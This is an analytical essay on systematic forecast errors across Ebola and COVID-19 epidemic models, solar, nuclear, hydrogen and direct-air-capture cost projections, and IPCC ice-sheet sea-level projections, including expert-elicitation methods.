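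CDC's Ebola model projected 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014 without further action, but there were 6,525. To estimate how many there would have been without further action, Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, later fitted the same model to the actual course of the epidemic. They then removed the effect of treatment units, community care and safe burials from 23 September onwards, which added about 9,100 cases, for a total of roughly 15,300. The original projection looked only two months ahead and was still 50% above that estimate.

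This remainder could be too low or too high. If the model makes Ebola spread too fast, it also exaggerates how many cases the measures prevented, and the true remainder is larger. But people may have changed their behaviour before 23 September, which would make it smaller. Weekly cases in Liberia peaked between 14 and 20 September, before the projection appeared, according to CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014).

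Other forecasts also suggest that leaving out interventions was only part of the problem. Chretien and colleagues found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no new measures overestimated cases. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* overestimated cases in Liberia even in its scenario where transmission fell. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which four of seven "best case" predictions were higher than the actual death toll.

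Chowell and colleagues attribute much of the overshoot to Ebola's spread through small circles of close contacts. More than 70% of infections passed between members of the same extended family. Within districts, growth was slower than exponential from the start. This was true even before any large response in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began. The slower growth wasn't visible in national totals, which combined local outbreaks that had started at different times, and district figures became public only in November 2014.

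Models that restrained growth, for example by letting transmission decay over time, had about 90% less error in Chretien and colleagues' analysis. This trend damping worked well for an epidemic that was about to stop. It is less suitable for a disease such as influenza, which spreads through the air and, as Chowell and colleagues note, grows almost exponentially at first.

### Why the error changes direction

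In April 2020, the CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week it combined forecasts from many teams into a single forecast, called an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covers 28 models that forecast weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, over a 79-week period. The ensemble had 39% less error than a baseline that repeated the latest weekly figure, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes.

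In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The bias was stronger in forecasts made four weeks ahead than in those made one week ahead.

Case forecasts had the same bias and were less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) analysed 9.7 million of these forecasts. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, their 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Deaths are easier to forecast because reported cases rise some weeks before deaths do, while no equally dependable signal precedes a rise in cases.

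A hypothetical wave shows how such a pattern can arise. Cases stay at 100 in weeks 1 and 2, double in each of the next two weeks, hold steady for a week, then halve in each of the following two. Each week, one forecaster expects the previous week's growth to continue, and another expects case numbers to stay the same.

| Week | Actual cases | Forecast: same growth | Forecast: no change |
|---|---|---|---|
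| 3 (rise begins) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 (peak) | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 6 (fall begins) | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 8 (fall ends) | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The no-change forecast is too low throughout the rise and too high throughout the fall. American forecasts made a milder version of the same errors. Lopez and colleagues found that in many of the worst periods the teams predicted a rise or a fall, but a slower one than occurred. The same-growth forecast is wrong only at the turns, being too low when the wave begins, too high around the peak and too low when the wave ends. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 forecasts of daily cases and found that they performed worst when the epidemic was changing quickly, for example around peaks.

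Both forecasters lag because they learn about a change in R only after it has affected the counts. Modellers could anticipate the change, but only 7 of the 28 models of deaths and 3 of the 26 models of cases assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

Over the whole made-up wave, the average log error of both forecasts is zero, but either forecaster would look slow to someone who examined only the rise. Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models on turning points alone, because this rewards models that always predict dramatic changes. Even an ideal forecaster who could not tell whether cases were about to rise or fall would forecast too low in the weeks when they rose. Forecasts that are too low during rises and too high during falls are therefore weak evidence of a mistake. The narrow intervals are better evidence, since only one of the teams forecasting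 cases had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level.

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that intervals for influenza also failed most often when American hospital admissions were changing quickly. Between October 2022 and January 2023, as admissions rose and peaked, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes, and that model relied on human judgement. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, by contrast, about 90% of outcomes fell within the 90% intervals, even though influenza admissions around the peak were hard to predict.

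How far ahead forecasts looked helps explain why those for Ebola and COVID-19 erred in opposite directions. A forecast made while an epidemic is growing tends to be too low if its target date comes before the peak, but extending the growth past the peak gives a figure that is too high, as happened with Ebola. *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* found overestimates in 6 of 12 forecasts, and the largest came before the outbreak had peaked. Over a still longer period, a second wave can make the forecast too low again, as happened with COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

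### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the epidemic they describe. Chowell and colleagues think the alarming early projections for Ebola probably helped bring about the strong international response. If so, the projection of 550,000 cases did not come true partly because people responded to it.

A forecaster might try to allow for such reactions in advance. The US hub asked its teams to submit forecasts that accounted for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues say that most models assumed a particular course of events. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, show that even a forecaster who anticipates reactions perfectly may have good reason to publish a biased figure. They made this argument about central banks, whose inflation forecasts influence interest rates and therefore inflation.

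The same reasoning can apply to hospital beds. Suppose that without any new response a region would be short of 1,000 beds. The government sees only the published forecast of the shortage, f, and reduces the shortage by b × f, leaving the region short of 1,000 − b × f beds. If the forecaster knows that b is 1, the right forecast is 500, because the government then finds 500 beds and the region is still 500 short.

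Now suppose that b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. A forecast of 500 leads to a shortage of 750 or 250. It is correct on average but always misses by 250, so its mean squared error is 62,500. A forecast of 471 leads to a shortage of 765 or 294. The average shortage, 529, is now higher than the forecast, but the mean squared error falls to about 58,800. A higher forecast provokes a bigger response, and the response is the uncertain part, so the forecaster gains accuracy by holding the figure down a little. If b has mean m and variance v, the forecast with the smallest squared error is

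f = 1,000·(1 + m) / ((1 + m)² + v)

and the average outcome is 1 + v/(1 + m) times the forecast. When the forecaster is certain about the reaction, v is zero and the bias disappears.

A bias can also be justified when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu mention the older argument that a forecaster should lean towards the less harmful one. For a hospital, having empty beds is usually less harmful than having too few, which would favour forecasts that are too high.

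In the example, uncertainty about the government's reaction makes the outcome exceed the forecast by 12.5% on average. Explaining the British experts' error on deaths this way would require a factor of 2.5. If m is 1, v would have to be 3, a spread so wide that governments would often respond to a warning by making the epidemic worse. The experts also probably did not expect their answers to an informal survey to change government policy.

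## Why solar power outran its forecasts and other technologies did not

An epidemic is often over before forecasters can learn much from their mistakes, but solar power has been growing for more than sixty years. Forecasters who could look back on decades of that growth still expected too little of it. In the 1970s, however, forecasters expected far too much of nuclear power, and in 2022 they expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

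### The solar loop

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). By 2023 a watt of solar panel cost about 26 cents. As manufacturers make more panels, they find cheaper ways to make them. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which leads to more production. Researchers writing in Renew Economy, an Australian energy news site, say that a solar farm usually takes only a year to build, while an offshore wind farm can take three. Investors can therefore act on a lower price sooner.

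The link from production to cost is called Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936:

cost = a·Q^(−b)

Q is the number of units ever produced, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how strongly experience lowers the cost. Each time Q doubles, the cost falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−b).

For solar, b can be calculated from two rates. The world's solar energy output grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*), and the cost of panels has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990 (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*). When production grows steadily, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so 1.44^(−b) must equal 0.88. That makes b about 0.35, which means the cost falls by about 22% each time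 cumulative production doubles. If a panel costs $1,000 when the world has made 100 gigawatts (GW), it will cost $785 at 200 GW, $616 at 400 GW and $483 at 800 GW.

The strength of the whole loop also depends on the buyers. Suppose annual sales rise by e% whenever the price falls by 1%. Sales are then proportional to cost^(−e), and because cost is proportional to Q^(−b),

dQ/dt = r·Q^(b·e)

This is the growth equation dx/dt = r·x^p again, with p = b·e. If b is 0.35, growth is exponential only when e is about 2.9, so that a 1% price cut raises annual sales by nearly 3%. If buyers respond less than that, growth will be slower than exponential unless something else, such as a subsidy, compensates. If experience raises costs, b is negative and the loop slows growth.

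It is hard to prove that production causes the fall in cost. Costs might instead fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, which is a generalised form of Moore's law, originally a description of computer chips. While production grows exponentially, this rule gives much the same forecasts as Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors were highly correlated. The forecasts differ once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12–15 under Wright's.

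### How forecasters lost the loop

A forecaster can know Wright's law, use the right value of b and still be much too slow. Suppose solar has been growing by 44% a year, and the forecaster expects annual sales to stay at last year's level. Ten years later, cumulative production has risen fourfold in the forecast and 38-fold in reality. Costs have fallen by 39% in the forecast (about 5% a year) and by 72% in reality (about 12% a year). The error is hard to notice because the forecast is consistent with itself. Flat sales slow the fall in costs, and the higher costs then make flat sales look plausible.

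Published projections were slower still. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 of them, which nine teams had produced with integrated assessment models. These models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and the UN's climate panel relies on them. The average projected fall in the cost of installed solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and every projected fall was below 6% a year. The actual fall was 15% a year, which gives a pace ratio of about 6. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually cost about $20.

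These projections all concern one technology in one decade, so their errors are closely related, and that decade was unusually good for solar. Even a forecast that extended the long-run fall of 12% a year would have been too slow, with a pace ratio of about 1.3. But that error is small compared with a ratio of 6, so luck explains little of the larger error.

Much of the rest came from limits that modellers had set by hand. Many models calculate the cheapest path for the energy system, assuming future costs are known perfectly. If such a model includes Wright's law, it may project solar installation at an impossible speed, because installing panels makes them cheaper. To prevent this, modellers cap how fast a technology can spread and set a floor on its cost. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below these floors. They also point out that both limits always push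 projections towards less solar power at a higher price.

The modellers had reason to be cautious. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies stays roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about as much now as they did 140 years ago, and the agencies' projections for them have been better than those for solar. With no data on a new technology, a forecaster would be right to doubt that its cost would fall by 12% a year for decades. By 2010, however, forecasters had decades of data on solar, and technologies that improve tend to keep improving at a similar rate.

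*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested experts' forecasts and those of simple statistical models based on Wright's and Moore's laws. It checked forecasts for six energy technologies from various past years against costs in 2019. The models' medians were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. For costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. But all the methods, including the statistical ones, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Exponential growth bias cannot be the whole explanation, because statistical models don't rely on human intuition about compounding. Progress in these technologies must also have been faster than their own history suggested.

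*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind experts, too, lowered their cost forecasts between 2015 and 2020, partly because they had seen costs fall over those five years.

Statistical models can forecast well over longer periods. Way and colleagues describe a 2010 forecast of solar costs in 2020, based on Wright's law, as far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the modelling teams or the International Energy Agency (IEA). One success could be luck, but researchers have also tested the method on historical data for 50 technologies. They made about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

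In this test, however, Way and colleagues gave the method the real production figures for the years it was forecasting, so it only had to predict the cost. A forecaster in 2010 had to predict production too, and one who expected flat sales would have forecast the cost poorly even with a good formula.

### Scenarios and predictions

The best-known slow forecasts of solar growth come from the IEA, an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy. *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) introduces a new book about how consistently the agency has underestimated solar. Way and colleagues also say that its projections for solar, wind and batteries systematically underestimated deployment and overestimated costs.

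The agency replies that its yearly *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the IEA's summary of the 2025 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in place, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds those that governments have formally proposed. If a government later introduces a new subsidy, the extra panels do not show that either scenario was wrong. As with the Ebola projection of 550,000 cases, testing the model means comparing what happened with what the model would have shown under the policies governments actually adopted.

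Way and colleagues compared real solar costs with the projections that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. This comes close to testing whether weak policy assumptions caused the errors in cost forecasts. If they did, these projections should have been about right or too low, but they were still consistently much too high.

The agency's description of its scenarios also weakens the defence. The agency says that its Current Policies Scenario takes "a cautious perspective" on how fast new technologies spread, which is an assumption about technology and power grids as well as about laws. In the 2025 edition of this scenario, yearly solar additions in the power sector stay at around 540 GW until 2035. Installed capacity would have more than tripled by then, and with b at 0.35 panels would cost roughly a third less, yet annual sales would not have grown. Sales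 might indeed stay flat if grids cannot take the power, but assuming that they cannot is a prediction about grids.

Readers often treat scenarios as predictions. The TaiyangNews headline *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* presents the scenario figure as a forecast. The choice of scenarios is also partly political. The IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration, as Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* explains. In the same edition's Stated Policies Scenario, solar grows by 344% by 2035, or about 15% a year. The main scenarios changed little in the newest edition, published in November 2026, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.

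The agency also publishes forecasts in the ordinary sense in a separate series called *Renewables*. The table compares recent ones with those of BloombergNEF, a private research firm. The 2026 figures in the last column are estimates from November of that year.

| Forecast | Year of installation | Forecast, GW | Latest figure, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, *Renewables 2025* | 2025 | nearly 600 | 634 |
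| IEA, *Renewables 2025* | 2026 | over 500 | 547 |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | 2026 | 649 | 556 |

*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) gives the latest figures. In April, the agency had counted 605 GW for 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), so its forecast was very close on the first count and about 5% too low on the later one. BloombergNEF's forecasts have usually been too low as well. Its first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011, according to pv magazine, but its August forecast for 2026 now looks 17% too high.

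Solar installations are set to fall in 2026 for the first time in more than a decade. China, which installed over 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, now makes producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices. BloombergNEF lowered its forecast by 93 GW in about three months, so its large error, like those of the epidemic modellers, came at a turning point. The IEA had expected a dip a year in advance and named China as one cause. This success is less impressive than it seems, because a forecaster who keeps expecting growth to slow will be right when it does.

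The agency now forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar over 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year, slightly less than the world installed in 2025. There are better reasons for caution this time, although the agency may again be leaving out the feedback loop that drives solar's growth. At past growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that growth has to slow before then. In several large markets, operators already have to switch off solar farms at some hours to protect the grid.

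Solar still supplied only a little over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. The present limit is how much power grids can use around midday, and batteries raise that limit by storing some of it for the evening. The battery storage market grew by an average of 90% a year over five years, TaiyangNews reports. A forecast of flat solar sales will be too slow if cheap batteries raise the limit faster than new panels add midday power.

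### Technologies that fell short

Way and colleagues find that nuclear energy grew in the 1970s at rates similar to those of solar, wind and batteries in recent years. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be running in the United States by 2000, but about 100 were.

No one could have predicted nuclear power's slowdown from the growth in its output alone. But its costs rose, unlike those of solar power. In terms of Wright's law, b was negative, so building more reactors did nothing to attract the next buyer. Electricity demand also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and accidents increased public opposition. Falling costs would have given nuclear power some protection against these setbacks.

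Nuclear capacity has stagnated for more than two decades, but the IEA expects it to rise by at least a third by 2035. More than 70 GW is under construction, and technology companies have agreements or expressions of interest for 30 GW of small modular reactors, mostly to power data centres. These reactors are meant to let manufacturers build the same unit many times. If they get cheaper with repetition, that will be good evidence that the size of the old plants helped keep their costs high.

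Green hydrogen is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture removes carbon dioxide (CO2) from ordinary air. Forecasters considered both in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, made up of domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests). The table shows their median forecasts for 2024 and the outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

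| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO2 captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. For air capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. These are large errors for forecasts only two years ahead. Participants in the same tournament underestimated the speed of AI progress, so they can't simply have been optimists or pessimists about technology.

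The forecast error for air capture exaggerates how badly people misjudged the technology. The world captured so little carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 that one large plant opening on time could have multiplied the total many times over. A forecaster who trusted a construction schedule would have missed by a huge factor, even with sensible views about how costs develop, though experts should know that such schedules often slip.

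Across the whole tournament, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly. Such a rule would have been harder to apply to hydrogen, because the record for electrolysers, the machines that split water to produce it, is short and erratic. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data, its forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers than for solar, wind and batteries. The method allowed for this by giving wide ranges, which suit a short record better than a single figure such as $3.50 per kilogram.

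Much of the hydrogen forecast would remain uncertain even if the learning rate were known exactly. *The structure of technological learning* shows that electrolyser projections can differ widely at the same learning rate, depending on which parts of a project get cheaper and whether experience with one design or in one country helps the others. Suppose a plant costs $100, with $40 for the stack, where the water is split, and $60 for everything else. If learning cuts costs by 20% each time production doubles, then after five doublings the plant will cost $33 if learning applies to all of it, but $73 if it applies only to the stack.

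### What the successful technologies had in common

Three differences could explain why forecasters underestimated the growth of some technologies and overestimated that of others. Solar panels are small and identical, while nuclear plants are large projects that engineers adapt to each site. Some technologies can sell to an existing market, while others have few buyers without government support. Some also had a long record of falling costs when forecasters made their predictions.

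| Technology | Units | Market at the time | Record of costs | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | small, standard | growing from niches | decades of decline | too slow |
| Batteries | small, standard | large | decades of decline | too slow |
| Onshore wind | large turbines, work on site | large | decades of decline | too slow |
| Nuclear, 1970s | large, adapted to site | large | short, then rising | too fast |
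| Green hydrogen | standard stacks, custom plants | small | short, erratic | too fast |
| Direct air capture | mostly custom plants | very small | almost none | too fast |

Of the three explanations, only a long record of falling costs matches the forecasts in every row of the table. Unit size does not, since wind turbines are enormous and electrolyser stacks are much smaller. Nor does the existence of a market, because nuclear power stations sold into the same electricity market as other generators. But with six technologies and three explanations, one explanation could fit by chance, and all three were chosen after the outcomes were known.

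Evidence from outside the table also supports using the cost record as a guide. The tests on 50 technologies worked because rates of improvement persist, so a long record without improvement is informative too. Way and colleagues report that the cost of carbon capture and storage, which is related to direct air capture but takes CO2 from chimneys and industrial plants, has not fallen at all in 50 years of commercial use.

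Small units may matter because they produce such a record sooner. A gigawatt of solar takes about two million panels, while a single reactor can supply a gigawatt of nuclear power. Solar manufacturers therefore get far more chances to repeat and improve their work, and forecasters get a measurable trend much earlier. However, *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that technologies built from small units can spread faster than centralised plants, but that their growth is particularly hard to project, above all in the early years.

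For a technology without a cost record, it may help to ask experts about its design instead of its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a design is and how much it has to be customised, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but all three technologies were already familiar, and it is easier to see that a design is simple once it has become cheap.

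A long cost record can also mislead if it combines costs that change at different rates. The price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect onshore wind to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. In 2022, Farmer, Way and colleagues wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence for cost floors, but the wind floor is better founded than the ones they criticised because it comes from measuring each cost separately. The same method gives no such floor for solar, because its other costs have fallen by 12% a year, as have panel prices. A modeller in 2000 who expected installation costs to stop solar's decline would have been wrong.

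## How ice-sheet projections handled feedbacks they could not model

Energy modellers capped the growth of solar power in their projections even though they had an equation for the feedback loop that drove it. Scientists who project sea level had a harder problem because they knew ice sheets could speed up their own retreat but had no reliable equations for some of the processes involved, and they still had to publish a number.

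If all the ice on Greenland and Antarctica melted, sea level would rise by about 65 metres, so a loss of 1% would add about 65 centimetres. An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses it when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow into the ocean.

### Three feedbacks

The simplest feedback depends on the height of the ice surface. Air gets roughly 0.6 °C warmer with every 100 metres of descent. If melting lowers the surface of Greenland's ice sheet by 100 metres, the new surface lies in warmer air, melts faster and sinks further. This feedback is slow, because thinning of a metre a year takes a century to add 0.6 °C. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, also described two opposing effects. Melting steepens the slope near the edge, which counteracts the lowering, and thinner glaciers carry less ice to the sea.

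The second feedback arises because much of West Antarctica's ice rests on a bed that lies below sea level and gets deeper towards the interior. At the *grounding line*, the ice lifts off this bed and begins to float. If warm seawater melts the ice there, the line can move inland to where the ice is thicker, and thicker ice flows out much faster. If the flow rises with the fourth power of thickness, a 10% increase in thickness means that 46% more ice crosses each kilometre of the line. Snowfall doesn't increase to match, so the ice behind the line thins until it floats, and the line retreats again. The retreat can stop where the bed rises, or where floating ice in front of the glacier jams against islands and the sides of its bay.

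The third proposed feedback is the collapse of ice cliffs. On a warm enough coast, meltwater fills cracks in the floating ice and wedges them open until the ice breaks up, leaving a bare cliff at the grounding line. Ice is too weak to stand much more than 100 metres above the water, so a taller cliff would collapse under its own weight. If the bed deepens inland, each collapse would expose an even taller cliff, which would collapse in turn. The ice could retreat much faster this way than by flow alone, but nobody has seen this collapse become self-sustaining in Antarctica.

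### What the IPCC left out

Until the early 2000s, scientists put Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise at close to zero, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal. The IPCC's projections of sea-level rise for this century also fell with each report. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) gives the ranges as 0.31–1.1 metres in the 1990 report, 0.13–0.94 metres in 1996 and 0.09–0.88 metres in 2001.

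Then new observations showed parts of West Antarctica changing far more quickly than in the models. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes the IPCC's options for its 2007 report. The IPCC could have used the old models with a warning, published several rough estimates, or called its range a lower bound. Instead it calculated what it could, which was the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers, and snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. For the recent speed-up in ice flow, it assumed that the extra loss would continue at the same rate. This added 0.32 millimetres a year to the sea-level projection, or 3.5 centimetres in 110 years.

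The result was a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, in a table whose heading said that it excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The report stated that it left these out because models of key processes did "not yet exist". Many readers missed the heading, and a month later RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, explained that a range ending at 59 centimetres was "not the full story". In *Antarctica and the IPCC*, the glaciologist van den Broeke called the omission a painful message for the field.

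The IPCC's table assumed that the extra ice flow would stay constant, which put its figure near the bottom of the possibilities the IPCC had considered. The projected rise would be 2 centimetres lower if the speed-up faded over the century, but the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the speed-up grew in proportion to global warming. The IPCC declined to say which of the three assumptions was most likely.

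It also implied that the ice sheets would add almost nothing to sea level. In one medium-emissions scenario, the midpoints of the ranges are a 4.5-centimetre rise from Greenland's surface and a 7-centimetre fall from extra snow on Antarctica. Adding 3.5 centimetres for ice flow gives a total rise of about 1 centimetre in a century.

### How the projections have done so far

*Ice-sheet losses track high-end sea-level rise projections* (Slater, Hogg and Mottram, 2020) reports that satellites measured a 12.3-millimetre contribution from the ice sheets between 2007 and 2017, more than the 2007 projection gave for the whole century. That projection was clearly too slow for its first decade, though heavier Antarctic snowfall could still bring the century's total back down.

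The IPCC's next report, in 2013, did allow for faster ice flow, although few models could simulate it. Slater and colleagues compared its projections with the same ten years of measurements and found that ice loss was 45% above the central projection, a pace ratio of about 1.45. The table shows where the excess came from, in millimetres of sea-level rise a year.

| Component | Observed | Closest projection |
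|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, ice flow | 0.46 | 0.47 (central) |
| Antarctica, surface | 0.05 | −0.02 (high) |
| Greenland, ice flow | 0.26 | 0.22 (low) |
| Greenland, surface | 0.46 | 0.36 (high) |
| Total | 1.23 | 1.39 (high) |

Ice loss from faster flow, which had been widely feared, was close to the central projection in Antarctica and near the low end in Greenland. The excess loss came from the surface, mostly because unusual weather over Greenland caused episodes of extreme melting. The projections used yearly average temperatures, so they could not reproduce these episodes. Slater and colleagues warn that ten years of such variable losses may not represent the long-term trend. A forecast of a self-accelerating process can therefore be too slow for reasons other than the feedback.

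The longer record comes from IMBIE, a project that reconciles satellite measurements from many teams. It published assessments in 2012, 2018 and 2023, according to CPOM, a British polar research centre. The latest found that the ice sheets lost 7,560 billion tonnes between 1992 and 2020, enough to raise sea level by about 2.1 centimetres. Their share of sea-level rise grew from 5.6% in the early 1990s to 25.6%, SciTechDaily reports. Their largest annual loss was 612 billion tonnes, in 2019 (ICCI's *Latest IMBIE Report* (2023)).

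Losses have not risen every year since. Greenland lost 129 billion tonnes of ice in 2025, compared with an average of 219 billion in 2003–2024, according to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Snowfall was above average and melting was below average, but ice still flowed into the sea faster than usual. Scoring the projections on 2019 alone would give the opposite answer to scoring them on 2025 alone.

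The IPCC's 1996 projection was more accurate for total sea-level rise than for the ice sheets' contribution. Törnqvist, Dangendorf and colleagues compared it with thirty years of satellite data, as described in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. But its projection for the ice sheets was more than 2 centimetres too low. The projections for the other components must therefore have been about 1 centimetre too high in total, which partly offset the ice-sheet error.

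Errors in the other components may not offset the ice-sheet error again, and the same proportional error will matter more as the ice sheets' share of sea-level rise grows. The bias is also not the same everywhere. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections agreed with filtered satellite data over 96% of the ocean area, but tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water.

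### Asking the experts directly

When models leave something out, researchers can ask specialists for estimates. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) invited 26 ice-sheet experts to provide them for *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered again in 2012. Each gave a median and a 90% range for every question.

Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts by how well they answered four test questions with known answers. Experts scored well for accuracy if their ranges fitted those answers, and for informativeness if those ranges were also narrow. The product of the two scores set each expert's weight. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 experts and 16 test questions. Only eight experts passed the accuracy threshold,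 and the other 14 received no weight.

| Study | Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 3.5 °C | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019 | 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019 | 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

These figures cover the ice sheets alone. The long upper tail reflects the possibility that one of the feedbacks starts. In the 5 °C case, it pulls the mean up to 67 centimetres, well above the median of 51. By 2200 the 95th percentile reaches 7.5 metres.

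The experts became less certain between the two studies, though the comparison is rough because the warming scenarios differ. Bamber and colleagues give adjusted medians of 18 centimetres for 2 °C of warming and 43 for 5 °C, with 95th percentiles of 73 and 170. Interpolating linearly to the earlier study's 3.5 °C gives a median of about 30 centimetres, almost the same as in 2013, but a 95th percentile of about 120, up from 84. In the six years between the studies, researchers had proposed new ways for the ice to collapse but had not established how likely they were.

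The performance weighting is somewhat suspect. In the 2013 study, experts judged whether recent ice losses were a long-term trend or natural variability. With equal weights, the average probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both the 2010 and 2012 surveys. Performance weights lowered it to 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. In the 2019 study, the threshold that gave the best combined score would have given weight to only two experts.

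De Vries and van de Wal proposed combining the 2013 answers into a consensus instead. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that this amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles, and showed that such averages failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 expert panels. They also cited tests on 62 studies, in which weighting experts by their answers to some of the questions with known answers gave better results on the remaining questions than weighting them equally. This is good evidence that the method finds people who know the limits of their knowledge, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, because researchers could already look up the answers to all the test questions.

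Even the conversion from expert opinion to sea level involved an assumption about acceleration. The 2013 experts had estimated the *rate* of rise in 2100, with a median of 5.4 millimetres a year. Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would increase linearly from the current 0.9 millimetres a year, which gives a total rise of about 29 centimetres. If the rate instead grew by a constant percentage to the same endpoint, the total would be only 23 centimetres, because more of the growth would come late, but the rise would be accelerating more quickly in 2100.

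### Do scientists prefer undramatic answers?

Brysse and colleagues think the 2007 omission is part of a pattern. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, and call this "erring on the side of least drama". Restraint and scepticism are scientific virtues, so a failed dramatic forecast damages a scientist's reputation more than a failed undramatic one.

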